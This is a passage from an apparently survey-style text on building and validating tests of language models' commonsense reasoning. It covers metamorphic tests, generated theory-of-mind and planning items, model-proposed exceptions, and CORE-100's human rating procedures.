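In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 such relations from 44 papers. Most require the answer to stay the same after a change such as a typo, a synonym or an irrelevant sentence. Some require it to change, for instance when "before" and "after" are swapped. They programmed 36 of the relations and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average the models failed 18% of the tests.

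That figure is too high as an estimate of real faults. Cho and colleagues checked 937 failures by hand and judged only about 60% to be genuine, which would mean roughly one test in nine revealed a fault. They attribute most of the false alarms to the method. Automatic edits to language do not always preserve what they should, and using a language model to make them did not solve the problem. A builder who relies on such edits avoids the work of labelling but still has to read a sample of the failures.

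A relation can also have unstated preconditions. Changing the distance from 50 to 150 meters makes no difference to someone buying a gift card, but changing it to 15 kilometers does. For someone washing a car, distance should not matter at all. Yet when Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash, the preference for walking fell as the distance grew in all seven models they examined, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Testing the relation can reveal this dependence, but it would miss a model that is consistently wrong and recommends walking at every distance.

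### Random search and shrinking

A property-based test replaces chosen examples with random ones. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) states what such a test tries to establish:

∀*x* ∈ *X*: pre(*x*) ⇒ P(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

The property P must hold between the input *x* and the system's output for every *x* that satisfies the condition pre. The set of inputs *X* is usually too large to test in full, so the program draws a sample. Hypothesis, a widely used Python library, draws 100 inputs by default. In a larger version of the car-wash generator, pre would exclude contradictory situations, such as a car that is both at home and at the car wash, and P would require the model's answer to match the rule.

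Generating inputs and discarding the invalid ones can waste most of the effort. *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)* (Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos, 2026) compared generators on programs with planted bugs. On one data structure with strict rules, this method missed about half of the bugs, while a generator that built inputs through the program's own insertion function found all or nearly all of them. The equivalent for exception tests is to keep each new fact consistent with the earlier ones while building an item, instead of filtering out inconsistent items afterwards.

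Random inputs that fail tend to contain parts that are irrelevant to the failure. Keles and colleagues show a failing input with 31 elements, only one of which is needed to trigger the bug. The testing program can remove irrelevant parts by shrinking the input. It tries slightly smaller versions, keeps one that still fails, and repeats until no smaller version fails.

The same loop would work on questions. Suppose a model wrongly recommends walking to a car wash when the question gives the distance and also mentions a road trip, a loyalty card and rainy weather. The program deletes one detail at a time and reruns the question. If only deleting the distance removes the error, the builder learns that the error depends on the distance but not on the loyalty card.

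Deleting "I want to have my car washed" changes the right answer, so the program has to recompute the label after each deletion. Otherwise it will report false failures, a problem Keles and colleagues also describe for ordinary software. Language models also do not always repeat their answers, as Wunderlich's trial showed, so each step of the loop needs several tries. Even then, the result depends on the order of deletions. The search stops at a version it cannot reduce further, which may not be the smallest possible.

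### ACCORD

Questions from the car-wash generator take only one step of reasoning from the facts to the answer. In *ACCORD*, Roewer-Després, Feng and colleagues (2024) wanted to control the number of steps. Their generator adds invented facts to questions from CommonsenseQA, an existing multiple-choice test. One question is, "Where is the first place someone leaving the planet ends up?" The options include "pay debts", "galaxy", "outer space" and "orbit", and the ordinary answer is "outer space".

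The program builds items from six reasoning templates, each for one relation: X appears near Y, X causes Y, X is a part of Y, X is a type of Y, X is used for Y, and X has prerequisite Y. It builds each item in five steps.

1. A person writes a pairing template, which ties the options to the question. Here it is "Suppose that ... does (or does not) appear near the planet". If only one option is near the planet, that option is the answer.
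2. The program attaches further templates to form a tree. It allows only combinations that support a conclusion. If X is a part of Y and Y appears near Z, then X appears near Z. In the example, each option becomes a part of some object, and that object is or is not near the planet.
3. It copies the tree for every option, so that no option stands out because the text mentions it.
4. It fills the remaining gaps with objects that make the statements implausible. ACCORD calls this anti-factual grounding. The program looks for combinations missing from ConceptNet, the database that also supplied PaCo's statements.
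5. It puts "not" into the pairing template of every option except the one it has chosen as correct.

| Option | Supposed to be a part of | Near the planet, ordinary answer correct | Near the planet, other answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay debts | Forest | No | Yes |
| Galaxy | Coat | No | No |
| Outer space | Watch | Yes | No |
| Orbit | Story | No | No |

The last two columns describe two versions of the item. In one, the watch appears near the planet and outer space is a part of the watch, so the answer is "outer space". In the other, the forest appears near the planet and the answer is "pay debts". The two versions differ only in the position of one missing "not", so they form a minimal pair. Roewer-Després and colleagues call the version whose correct answer agrees with ordinary knowledge factual and the other anti-factual.

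Each statement on the path from an option to the planet counts as one hop, and the example has two. Larger trees also contain distractors, which are statements off the path. A tree with *n* hops and *d* distractors has *T* = *n* + *d* statements. From 74 questions and 93 handwritten pairing templates, the program generated 245,514 trees of one to five statements. Roewer-Després and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B on a sample of 2,864.

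All three models did worse as the number of hops increased, and much worse on anti-factual than on factual versions. With more than a few hops, their anti-factual accuracy fell below random guessing. At a fixed number of hops, adding distractors lowered accuracy slightly. If hops and distractors had not been counted separately, distractors would have seemed to raise accuracy, because a tree of fixed size with more distractors has fewer hops.

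A confused model would guess and score near chance, so a score below chance suggests a habit. A model that ignores the invented facts and gives the ordinary answer will be right on every factual version and wrong on every anti-factual one. Roewer-Després and colleagues conclude that the models recite more than they reason. That may be too harsh, because "pay debts" is not a place, and a sensible reader might reject it regardless of the invented facts about forests. The researchers concede that the items feel contrived and resemble logic puzzles, and they did not have people answer them. They argue that the formal construction guarantees the labels and that hurried crowd workers would do poorly. But if people would do poorly too, a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks common sense.

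The labels also depend on ConceptNet. If a true statement is missing from it, the program may treat that statement as implausible, though a further check reduces the risk. The larger limitation for exception tests is that ACCORD's anti-factual items test a different skill from the car-wash question. They require a model to set ordinary knowledge aside in favour of stated facts, whereas the car-wash question requires it to supply a fact from ordinary knowledge, and a model could be good at either and bad at the other.

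### Tracking who knows what

Some generators simulate a small world and derive the labels from its state. Several test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. In the classic experiment, two people are in a room, one leaves, and the other moves an object to a new container. The person who left will look for it in the old place.

ToMi, a 2019 dataset, produces such stories from six types of sentence and labels them by the rule that a character knows the object's new location only if they were in the room during the move. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, found that the rule can fail. In one story, Ethan leaves the front yard for the kitchen, and Oliver, still in the yard, moves an object from a basket to another container. ToMi's label is that Ethan thinks the object is in the basket. Of the people they asked,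 80% agreed when the object was a hat and the new container a box, but 20% agreed when the object was an apple and the container a pantry. Pantries are usually in kitchens, so people reasoned that Ethan would know where the apple was.

The program created this exception by accident. ToMi's designers treated the nouns as interchangeable, but the labelling rule relied on an unstated assumption that Ethan is somewhere else when the object arrives, and the choice of "pantry" broke it. Sclar and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a sentence that gives the location of each container. They also found that training on the template produced brittle models. A version of GPT-3 trained on 6,000 ToMi examples scored 98.5% on ToMi but between 32% and 68% on three sets of stories that combined the same kinds of event differently.

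Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, present a larger generator called ExploreToM. Its program stores what is true, what each character believes, and what each character believes about the others' beliefs. Every action is a function that checks a precondition and then updates all three. For Beth to leave the kitchen, she must be in it. Let *W* be the people in the kitchen at that moment. Afterwards, for each person *p*,

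belief of *p* about Beth = "not in the kitchen" if *p* ∈ *W*, and unchanged otherwise.

The program can then answer "Does Anne believe that Beth is in the kitchen?" without querying a model. This update rule is another generalisation with exceptions, since it implies that people who did not see Beth leave will still believe she is there hours later.

Most random stories are useless for testing beliefs. Only 13% of those with two people and two object movements contained any question whose answer depended on whose beliefs it concerned, compared with 32% of those with four of each. The car-wash generator has the same problem with flips. ExploreToM therefore searches for hard stories by extending those on which the target model has been least accurate so far.

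The abstract reports accuracies as low as 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama 3.1 70B, but these come from the hardest of 18 combinations of actions. On a random sample of the questions built against each model, which covered a wider range of belief questions, GPT-4o scored 61% and Llama 57%. Both sets of scores are for 2024 models on stories selected because those models failed them.

ExploreToM's labels were less reliable when its stories were worded more naturally. A human check confirmed 99 of 100 labels on the bare story outlines, which read like lists of actions, but only 89 of another 100 after a language model had rewritten outlines as prose. ExploreToM therefore uses only the outlines for testing. Adding a new action also takes a lot of work, because a programmer has to write out every effect on the world and on each person's beliefs. ExploreToM saves some of this work by treating actions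 with the same effects on belief, such as peeling an apple and covering it in chocolate, as one.

Another generator, built on ExploreToM's program, turns questions into tasks. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models a goal, such as making one character believe that another is in the break room, and let them move people and objects to achieve it. The program checks only whether the final state matches the goal, so it can accept solutions that nobody wrote down. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants. Slater and colleagues also set every goal in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception, which amounts to an invariance test. The models' success varied more between places than people's did.

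### What a tracking test measures

A test of reasoning about beliefs may mostly measure how well a model keeps track of events. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a language model translate stories into formal actions. A program then checked each action's preconditions, computed the state after every step, and gave the result to the model that answered the question. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 88.3% on one benchmark and from 41.8% to 88.8% on another. People score 82.5% and 93.5% on these benchmarks, respectively. Most of the original difficulty was therefore in following events. ExploreToM's results also suggest this, since GPT-4o did worse on questions that everyone in the story would answer the same way (37%) than on questions whose answer depended on the character (58%).

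Long stories can therefore make the results of an exception test hard to interpret. If a model has to follow fifteen events before it reaches the broken precondition, it may answer wrongly only because it lost track of the events. Asking a plain question about the state, such as where the car is now, helps to distinguish this from a failure to recognise the exception. Yi and colleagues' method can also fail without warning. In one case the translation classified a kitchen cabinet as a place instead of an object, so the program rejected every attempt to open it, and the model had to answer from a history in which nobody had looked inside.

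Another problem is that models may score well on a familiar template because they recognize it. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that models' reasoning sometimes includes a remark that the story is a classic false-belief test. Yi and colleagues chose newer benchmarks partly because earlier work had reported near-perfect scores on ToMi and similar datasets.

### Coded preconditions and simulated physics

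Planning researchers have written down preconditions for decades because planning software needs them. *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) uses eight small worlds from planning competitions, with blocks to stack or trucks to drive. A solver computes the state after each action and lists which actions are possible next. Templates turn the results into questions, such as which action in a sequence is the first that cannot be carried out. That action is an exception in the sense used here because one of its preconditions does not hold.

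On such questions, the tested models averaged 58.7%. Handa and colleagues then added indirect effects, such as a block being "stable" only if it is on the table with nothing on top of it. GPT-4o got none of these questions right, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 18.4% right. Both models are from 2024, so the scores mainly show which questions were hard then.

The solver makes the labels dependable, but the items come with a description of the world's rules, so they test whether a model can apply stated preconditions over as many as 19 steps. A builder could bring them closer to testing common sense by leaving out any rule that every adult knows, such as that a truck can be in only one place at a time. The solver would still use the rule to compute the labels, but the model would have to supply it. People would have to confirm that the omitted rule is obvious.

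Physics engines can compute labels that would be hard to write by hand. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) describes a generator that creates a random scene, simulates it, turns the recorded motion into training questions with answers, and removes duplicates and degenerate cases. Its scene language separates changes that affect the outcome from changes that usually do not. For a block hanging from a pulley, the mass matters and the length of the string typically does not. These are again directional and invariance tests, and the invariance again has an exception, because if the block swings like a pendulum, the length of the string affects how fast it swings.

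Video tests use simulation in a similar way. *WorldBench* (2026) has scenarios such as a bouncing ball or a row of dominoes, and makes 25 videos of each by varying the objects, their positions and their materials. IntPhys 2, described in *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), contrasts possible events with impossible ones, such as events that break the rule that hidden objects continue to exist. The builders decide which videos break a rule, so no one has to judge afterwards whether the event is possible. Models often did no better than chance, while people scored close to perfect.

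Simulation suits preconditions about weight, support or position. A physics engine could test whether a sofa is too heavy for a hand cart, and repeat the test for thousands of sofas and carts, but it couldn't establish that the furniture shop has closed.

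## Having language models propose exceptions

Unlike a physics engine, a language model has learned from many texts that mention shops closing, so it can propose a closed furniture shop as an exception without anyone coding that case. But its proposals may be false, irrelevant or repetitive, and most of the effort goes into restricting and sorting them.

### The exemplar generator

In *Penguins Don't Fly*, Allaway, Hwang and colleagues (2022) start from generics, statements such as "birds can fly" that express a rule without a word like "all" or "most". For each generic, their program generates instantiations, where the rule holds ("owls can fly"), and exceptions, where it doesn't ("penguins can't fly").

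A generic connects a concept *K* (birds) to a property *P* (fly) through a relation *r* (can). What counts as an exception depends on how closely *K* and *P* are connected.

| Category | Connection | Logical form | Form of the exception | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-definitional | The property is essential | *K* ∧ *r* ⇒ *P* | *K* ∧ *r* ∧ an alternative to *P* | "Stars produce radiation"; "Stars produce light" |
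| Principled | The association is strong | *K* ∧ *P* ⇒ *r* | *K* ∧ ¬*r* ∧ *P* | "Birds can fly"; "Penguins can't fly" |
| Characterizing | The connection is looser but not accidental | Either of the above | Either of the above | "Cars have radios"; "Newer cars don't have radios" |

Every star produces radiation, so an exception in the first row only counters the idea that stars produce nothing else. An instantiation always has the form *K* ∧ *r* ∧ *P*.

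These forms yield seven templates, four for exceptions and three for instantiations. They differ in whether the sentence names the concept and property themselves or a subtype, such as penguins for birds. No exception template uses subtypes of both, because "penguins can't fly long distances" leaves open whether penguins can fly at all. The program then works as follows:

1. People assign the generic to a category, which determines the templates.
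2. The program collects subtypes from ConceptNet and from the language model GPT-3.
3. It writes the start of a sentence, such as "Penguins can't", and puts the generic and a word like "however" in front.
4. An older model, GPT-2, completes the sentence by constrained decoding, which favours likely text that also meets a rule about its words. After "Penguins can't", the text should include a form of "fly". After "Stars produce", it should avoid "radiation" and "x-rays".
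5. The program ranks the results by fluency and by whether a classifier thinks they contradict the generic (for exceptions) or follow from it (for instantiations).
6. A second classifier removes sentences that are false or too vague, such as "Birds can do things".
7. A third removes sentences that are irrelevant to the generic or do not fit the template.

From 653 generics, the program produced 52,768 candidates. The truth filter kept 28,317 of them, and the relevance filter then kept 18,859 (12,562 instantiations and 6,297 exceptions). But the relevance filter matched human labels for exceptions only 75% of the time. When people judged the five best exceptions for each generic, they accepted 61.6%. If the rest are no better, well over 2,000 of the 6,297 exceptions are invalid.

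Allaway and colleagues report that their method's precision was 12.8 percentage points higher than GPT-3's, averaged over four comparisons. For exceptions alone, the gain was 11.5 points on the top-ranked sentence and 5.3 on the top five. GPT-3 received three examples of each template, and they note that they were not trying to get the best possible results from it.

Few of the exceptions would suit a commonsense test. In a comparison of the templates, 1,312 of the 1,385 exceptions came from the two templates that name an alternative. One such exception was that semiautomatics can be used for target practice, which is compatible with guns being used for hunting. Only the other 73 denied that something has the property, and people accepted about 40% of those.

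Knowledge bases were a poor source of exceptions because they rarely record any. Even as a source of subtypes, ConceptNet led to 10,496 candidates, compared with 42,272 with GPT-3. The relevance filter accepted a similar share of each (33% and 36%), so ConceptNet's main weakness was that it produced too few candidates. It tends to lack phrases with a modifier, such as "young Arctic fox", which is a serious gap for exception tests because an exception often depends on an object's condition rather than its type.

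All of this work dates from 2022 and used GPT-2, which could not follow instructions and produced only a seventh as many distinct candidates without the constraints. Builders can now give a current model the template as an ordinary request, and can use further model calls in place of classifiers that needed thousands of human labels. Newer models can also partly handle exceptions that someone else states. *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024) found that seven models responded to such exceptions much as people do, though their reasoning was not consistent. Builders still have to generate far more candidates than they need and discard many of them.

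### Controlled rewriting

Another approach is to have a model rewrite an existing item. For *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2 on pairs of similar sentences to turn any sentence into a close variant. The user can mark where the change should go and choose one of eight types: negation, quantity, swapped phrases, a new word, a new phrase, an insertion, a deletion or a new sentence structure. Polyjuice turned "It is great for kids" into "It is not great for kids" and "It is great for no one".

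Crowd workers rated 76% to 86% of the variants as fluent, depending on the dataset, and other workers labelled them. To make contrast sets, Wu and colleagues dropped every variant with the same label as the original, which removed 40% to 63% of them. A builder could keep these as invariance tests. Models lost 8.9 to 19.3 points of accuracy on the remaining variants, similar to the drops on the hand-made sets of Gardner and colleagues. For sentence-pair inference, labelling and quality control took about 36 seconds per variant, while writing one by hand takes about two minutes. Wu and colleagues base their claim of 70% less effort on this comparison.

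Automated rewriting can also produce edits that people neglect. Wu and colleagues showed 13 graduate students a model's prediction and a score for how much each word had influenced it, then asked them to write variants. In 84% of their edits, the students changed words with scores in the top 15%.

But Polyjuice's eight types describe changes to a sentence's wording, not to the situation it describes. If a user asks for an insertion in the car-wash question, the model may add "red" before "car" as readily as "broken-down". Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Polyjuice misses complex or context-dependent changes, which include most exceptions.

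Later systems prompt a general model instead of training a specialized one. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model labels a text, edits it as little as possible to flip the label, and then labels the edited text. In one variant, the model identifies which parts of the text led to its original label before making the edit. The model needs to label the edited text in a new conversation, according to *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), because its earlier answer would bias it. Single attempts often fail to change the label. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) got better results by giving the model feedback and letting it try again.

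These systems aim to flip a model's prediction, which *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) distinguishes from flipping the correct answer. Label flip rate, the usual measure of success, counts any change in the prediction, whether or not the correct answer changes. If a longer distance to the car wash made a model switch its answer from walking to driving, the edit would count as a success, even though driving was the right answer before and after the edit.

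### Using failures to find more failures

In Ribeiro and Lundberg's *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (2022), the language model writes the tests and a person judges them. Their tool, AdaTest, repeats four steps:

1. It selects seven existing tests on a topic, with some preference for those that the tested model failed, and puts them in a prompt for GPT-3.
2. GPT-3 writes between 25 and 150 similar tests.
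3. AdaTest runs them on the tested model and sorts them by how badly it fails.
4. A person reads the top few, rejects invalid ones and files the rest by topic, ready for the next prompt.

One user began with "This is not good", which a commercial sentiment model correctly gave no chance of being positive. Over several rounds, the user accepted "I didn't think the pizza was any good" (28% chance), the same complaint about Thai escargot (60%) and finally "I didn't think the eggs were very good" (94%).

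Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. In another study, 24 people without technical training looked for acceptable political statements that a content filter rated as toxic. They found about ten times as many with AdaTest as when they wrote tests unaided, but they always used AdaTest second, so some of the gain may come from practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most.

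The participants also wrote statements on behalf of the other political side, and independent raters approved these half as often as statements written for the participants' own side. A builder who wants exceptions from an unfamiliar trade or region should therefore involve people who know it.

Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, gave people more control with AdaTest++. This version of AdaTest accepts requests in ordinary language, has a "not sure" label and offers prompt templates based on how six experts worked. Six practitioners each spent half an hour using it to test either a sentiment model or a question-answering bot. They found 0.83 failures a minute, compared with 0.6 to 2 in earlier AdaTest studies, which had set narrower tasks.

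The language model wrote 80% of the failed tests in the sentiment task and 64% in the other, but people often decided what to test. One participant got the idea for arithmetic questions from a child's math textbook that happened to be nearby. Another, who knew about gender bias in models, asked for sentences about female priests. The six created 27 topics of their own, and only two overlapped, so one person's topics probably leave out a lot.

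People also looked for evidence that confirmed their suspicions. Two participants who thought the bot was bad at arithmetic did not save the questions it got right. A test built this way would lack the matched cases that show when the model fails and when it doesn't.

Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to image recognition in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*. They also had GPT-3 suggest topics, such as conditions in which a stop sign would be hard to see. Their 40 participants found nearly twice as many failures with the adaptive system as with a version that did not adapt. That version also lacked the suggested topics and automatic labels, so adaptation alone does not explain the difference. In a separate experiment that changed only whether the system adapted, the adaptive version still found significantly more failures.

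### Valid items that turn out too easy

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of DROP and of CondaQA, a reading test about negation. Instructions meant for crowd workers gave poor results. Results improved when the model wrote eight questions per passage and the researchers used further calls to check them, keeping the first that passed. One of the researchers then judged 88.7% of 100 DROP questions and 72.8% of 114 CondaQA questions to be valid. The same DROP prompt had scored 100% on a pilot of 16, so a small pilot can be misleading.

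Listing types of arithmetic reasoning in the prompt improved the DROP questions, but listing commonsense categories, including preconditions, made far more of the CondaQA questions invalid.

Sixteen language researchers compared generated items with human-written ones and often preferred the generated ones. Gill and colleagues then tested five models on valid items of both kinds. The table gives contrast consistency in percent.

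| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.5 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | 37.2 | 47.7 | 34.0 | 60.0 |
| o3-mini | 41.9 | 52.3 | 60.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.2 | 36.4 | 28.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.5 | 38.6 | 22.0 | 44.0 |

The generated DROP items were clearly easier for most models. On CondaQA, Llama fell from first place to last, which Gill and colleagues take as a sign that generated tests cannot even rank models reliably. But the percentages are only possible if there were 43 or 44 sets, so one set moves a score by more than two percentage points, and chance could explain much of the change. Filtering may also have made the generated items easier, since the researchers kept only items that at least two of three people answered the same way.

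Other studies report similar validity. In *YourBench* (2025), about 85% of the questions written by several models were valid after filtering. o3-mini's questions were very often valid but covered a narrow range, while Qwen2.5 32B's were more varied and slightly less valid, a difference that matters when generating exceptions.

*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) used models to insert errors into research papers. Annotators found that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's reasoning as intended, but only 79.4% were minimal. Anyone building minimal pairs can expect to trim some of a model's edits.

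### Measuring repetition

If a model proposes the same exception fifty times, the builder gains only one kind of exception. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and found that models repeated themselves and that different models often gave very similar answers. In their best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the answers seemed to form two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

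Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this description in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 such metaphors from 15 newer models and had a model label what each compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but there were 36 other comparisons, most of them rare. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 appeared only in the 132 answers that offered several metaphors. A builder will therefore probably get more kinds of exception by asking for a list of twenty than by asking for one exception twenty times.

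They also criticise a common measure of repetition, which turns answers into vectors and counts pairs with a similarity above 0.8. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas also exceeded 0.8, because answers to the same prompt share a subject and a style. The measure would be at least as unreliable for exceptions to a single rule.

Their alternative is to label each answer by its content and compute the effective number of kinds,

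exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* is the share of answers of kind *i*. Suppose a model proposes 50 exceptions for a car wash: 40 about closing time, five about a broken machine, three about a lack of water and two about roof boxes. The effective number is about 2.0, so the 50 proposals are only as varied as a list split evenly between two kinds.

### From a rule to a sorted list

Suppose a builder wants exceptions to the rule that a car wash cleans cars. The exemplar generator would probably treat this rule as quasi-definitional and propose that car washes clean vans, which is not an exception. With a better template, the builder asks for situations in which someone goes to a car wash and the car does not get clean. The builder can send this request once for each of the five families in Li and colleagues' grid and once without naming a family, since the open request may produce exceptions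 the grid leaves out.

A second model is worth trying, but it may mostly propose the same exceptions as the first. The builder can label the exceptions in both lists by kind and keep the second model only if it adds new kinds. A person has to sort the results, but may overlook the same things as a model. Steering the proposals towards cases that a model gets wrong is useful for finding that model's faults but, as with hand edits, is unsuitable for a test meant to compare models.

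The sorted list might look like this:

| Proposed exception | Decision | Reason or family |
|---|---|---|
| Car washes also clean vans | Discard | The rule still holds |
| The car wash is broken | Discard | Truism that fits any machine |
| It may rain tomorrow | Discard | Weakener with no single right answer |
| The owner walks there and leaves the car at home | Keep | Presence |
| A roof box makes the car too tall for the machine | Keep | Capability |
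| The water pipes have frozen | Keep | Validity |
| The seats are dirty, and the machine washes only the outside | Keep | Scope |
| The car wash closed at six | Keep | Procedural |
| The staff have gone home for the night | Merge | Same kind as closing time |

The surviving proposals still need rewording, because they state the problem outright. The roof-box proposal could become: "I'm about to drive to the automatic car wash. The roof box from our holiday is still on the car. Should I leave now or deal with the roof box first?" The correct answer is to deal with the roof box first. In the matching item, the roof box is in the garage and the correct answer is to leave now. Neither item mentions the height of the machine, so the model has to supply that fact. Other people still need to confirm both answers.

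## Checking that an altered item is valid

So far, only their author has judged the roof-box question and its matching item. Before giving either item to a model, the builder needs to know whether the edit changed only the intended fact, whether it changed the correct answer, whether other people agree with both answers, and whether the wording sounds natural. The grader also needs checking, because it can misgrade answers to a valid pair by applying one version's standard to the other.

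Li and colleagues ran all these checks for CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios they built after HOB to make stricter comparisons. Each scenario has an Active version, in which the hidden precondition is relevant to the choice, and a Removed version, in which it is not. For example, the roof box is on the car in the Active version and in the garage in the Removed version. The language model Claude drafted the texts, but Li and colleagues used only human ratings and audits to set the gold labels and choose which scenarios to keep.

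### One changed fact and a different answer

Li and colleagues count two versions as a minimal pair if they differ in length by at most two words and have a character similarity of at least 0.80, where 1 means identical text. The goal, the question and the two offered actions must also stay the same. The table compares CORE-100 with the 100 audited pairs from HOB, which had no such limits.

| | CORE-100 | HOB |
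|---|---|---|
| Mean difference in length (words) | 0.25 | 10.2 |
| Mean character similarity | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Median edit distance (tokens) | 2 | 18 |
| Pairs within the length limit | 100 | 13 |
| Pairs within the similarity limit | 100 | 7 |
| Pairs within both limits | 100 | 4 |

The CORE-100 column only confirms that Li and colleagues enforced their rule. The HOB column shows the risk of asking a person or a model to "rewrite the question so that the precondition no longer matters" without limiting the changes.

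A script cannot detect how many facts a small edit changes. Replacing "couch" with "lamp" makes the object lighter but also more fragile, so a careful buyer might drive it home. In each round of checking, Li and colleagues therefore had two auditors read every pair side by side and judge whether only the intended fact had changed. They had planned on five auditors but used two and required both to approve.

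The edit must also reverse the right answer, and no edit can do this for some scenarios. In one rejected candidate, the tempting option was to merge and deploy software without testing it, and raters disliked that option whatever the circumstances. In another, the tempting option's label named the service that the place did not offer. Builders will notice such problems sooner if they draft both versions before polishing either.

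### Versions with an added clause

A model that selects the option to carry the couch home may have overlooked the couch's weight or misread the choices. To distinguish these errors, CORE-100 has a third version of each scenario, called Explicit, which adds a clause that states the precondition but not the answer, such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry". If the model then chooses correctly, the choices and the layout probably did not cause the earlier error.

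The extra clause also makes the question longer and mentions the couch a second time, which might itself change a model's answer. The fourth version, SalienceControl, adds an irrelevant clause of the same length and form in the same place: "the couch has a light gray fabric cover". Comparing Explicit with SalienceControl isolates the effect of the clause's content. The irrelevant clause changed accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points in the ten models Li and colleagues tested.

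For the roof box, the Explicit clause could be "it makes the car too tall for the machine" and the control clause "it has a glossy black finish on the lid". Both have nine words. The control clause needs its own check, because saying that the lid does not close, for example, would add a second reason to deal with the box first.

HOB's explicit variants had no such control, and some changed the question itself. The explicit car-wash item states that the car is parked at home, then asks how to get it to the car wash, so walking is no longer one of the offered answers. CORE-100 has a smaller flaw in 150 of its 200 prompts with an added clause, where the clause starts with a lower-case letter after a full stop. This affects Explicit and SalienceControl alike, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them, but it is one more difference from the Active version.

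### Five raters for each version

Li and colleagues trained 22 annotators and paid them $35 an hour. Two served as the auditors and the other 20 rated the items. Each rater chose the better action or answered "both", "depends" or "neither", and then scored their own confidence and the naturalness of the text from 1 to 5.

Raters who see both the couch and the lamp can spot the edit and adjust their second answer. Survey researchers call such influences context effects, and *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026) explains that an earlier item can pull a later judgment towards it or push it away. CORE-100 avoids this with a Latin square, which rotates the versions among groups of raters. The 20 raters formed four groups of five, and each group saw a different version of each scenario, so every rater saw every scenario only once. The three rounds covered 100, 46 and 35 scenarios, giving 181 judgments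 per rater and 3,620 in all.

A scenario had to meet these conditions:

- At least four of the five raters agreed on the action.
- At most one rater abstained (which the first condition already implies if it counts all five).
- Mean confidence was at least 3.5.
- Both auditors approved the pair.
- Mean naturalness was at least 3.0.

Only 54 of the first 100 scenarios passed. The published counts imply that Li and colleagues dropped nine of the rest, rewrote the other 37 and added nine new ones. Of these 46, 28 passed. Fifteen rewritten scenarios failed again, and the rules allowed only one rewrite. In the last round, 18 of 35 passed, which brought the total to 100, and Li and colleagues discarded the other 17 without trying to repair them. Of the 141 candidates they drafted, they kept 100, excluded 24 for recorded reasons and left 17 unused. Anyone who starts from model-written drafts can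 expect about half to fail at first, even with careful drafting rules.

On the retained scenarios, raters chose the action that respects the precondition in 96.5% of ratings of Active versions and 9.8% of ratings of Removed versions. These figures overstate human performance, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because the same ratings were used to select the scenarios. The agreement rule alone guarantees at least 80% on every Active version and at most 20% on every Removed one. A fair human score would require new raters on the finished set.

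Five raters also make a coarse filter. If a share *p* of people prefer an action, the chance that at least four of five raters choose it is

5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

A scenario then has a 92% chance of passing when nine in ten people prefer the action, and a 34% chance when six in ten do. Both versions of a scenario have to pass, so if the two panels are independent, the chances for the pair fall to 84% and 11%. The rule therefore rejects about one good pair in six and accepts some that a larger panel would call doubtful.

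### Ten thousand answers to the car-wash question

Wunderlich's human panel shows that people can disagree about a label that seems obvious. About 2,850 of the 10,000 people chose to walk when shown the question without further context. Sampling error is less than one percentage point either way, so chance cannot explain the minority. Because only 71.5% chose to drive, the question would fail CORE-100's four-fifths rule, although a random panel of five would still reach four-fifths agreement on driving 56% of the time.

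Some of the 2,850 probably answered without much thought. Wunderlich describes the participants as having had "two buttons and no time to think". Rapidata, which ran the panel, places short tasks inside mobile apps and describes its service as suited to questions that people can answer in seconds. According to VentureBeat's *Rapidata emerges to shorten AI model development cycles from months to days*, users can choose these tasks instead of watching an advertisement. The company screens its annotators and keeps scoring them on tasks with known answers, which should remove people who tap at random but does not make anyone think carefully about where the car is.

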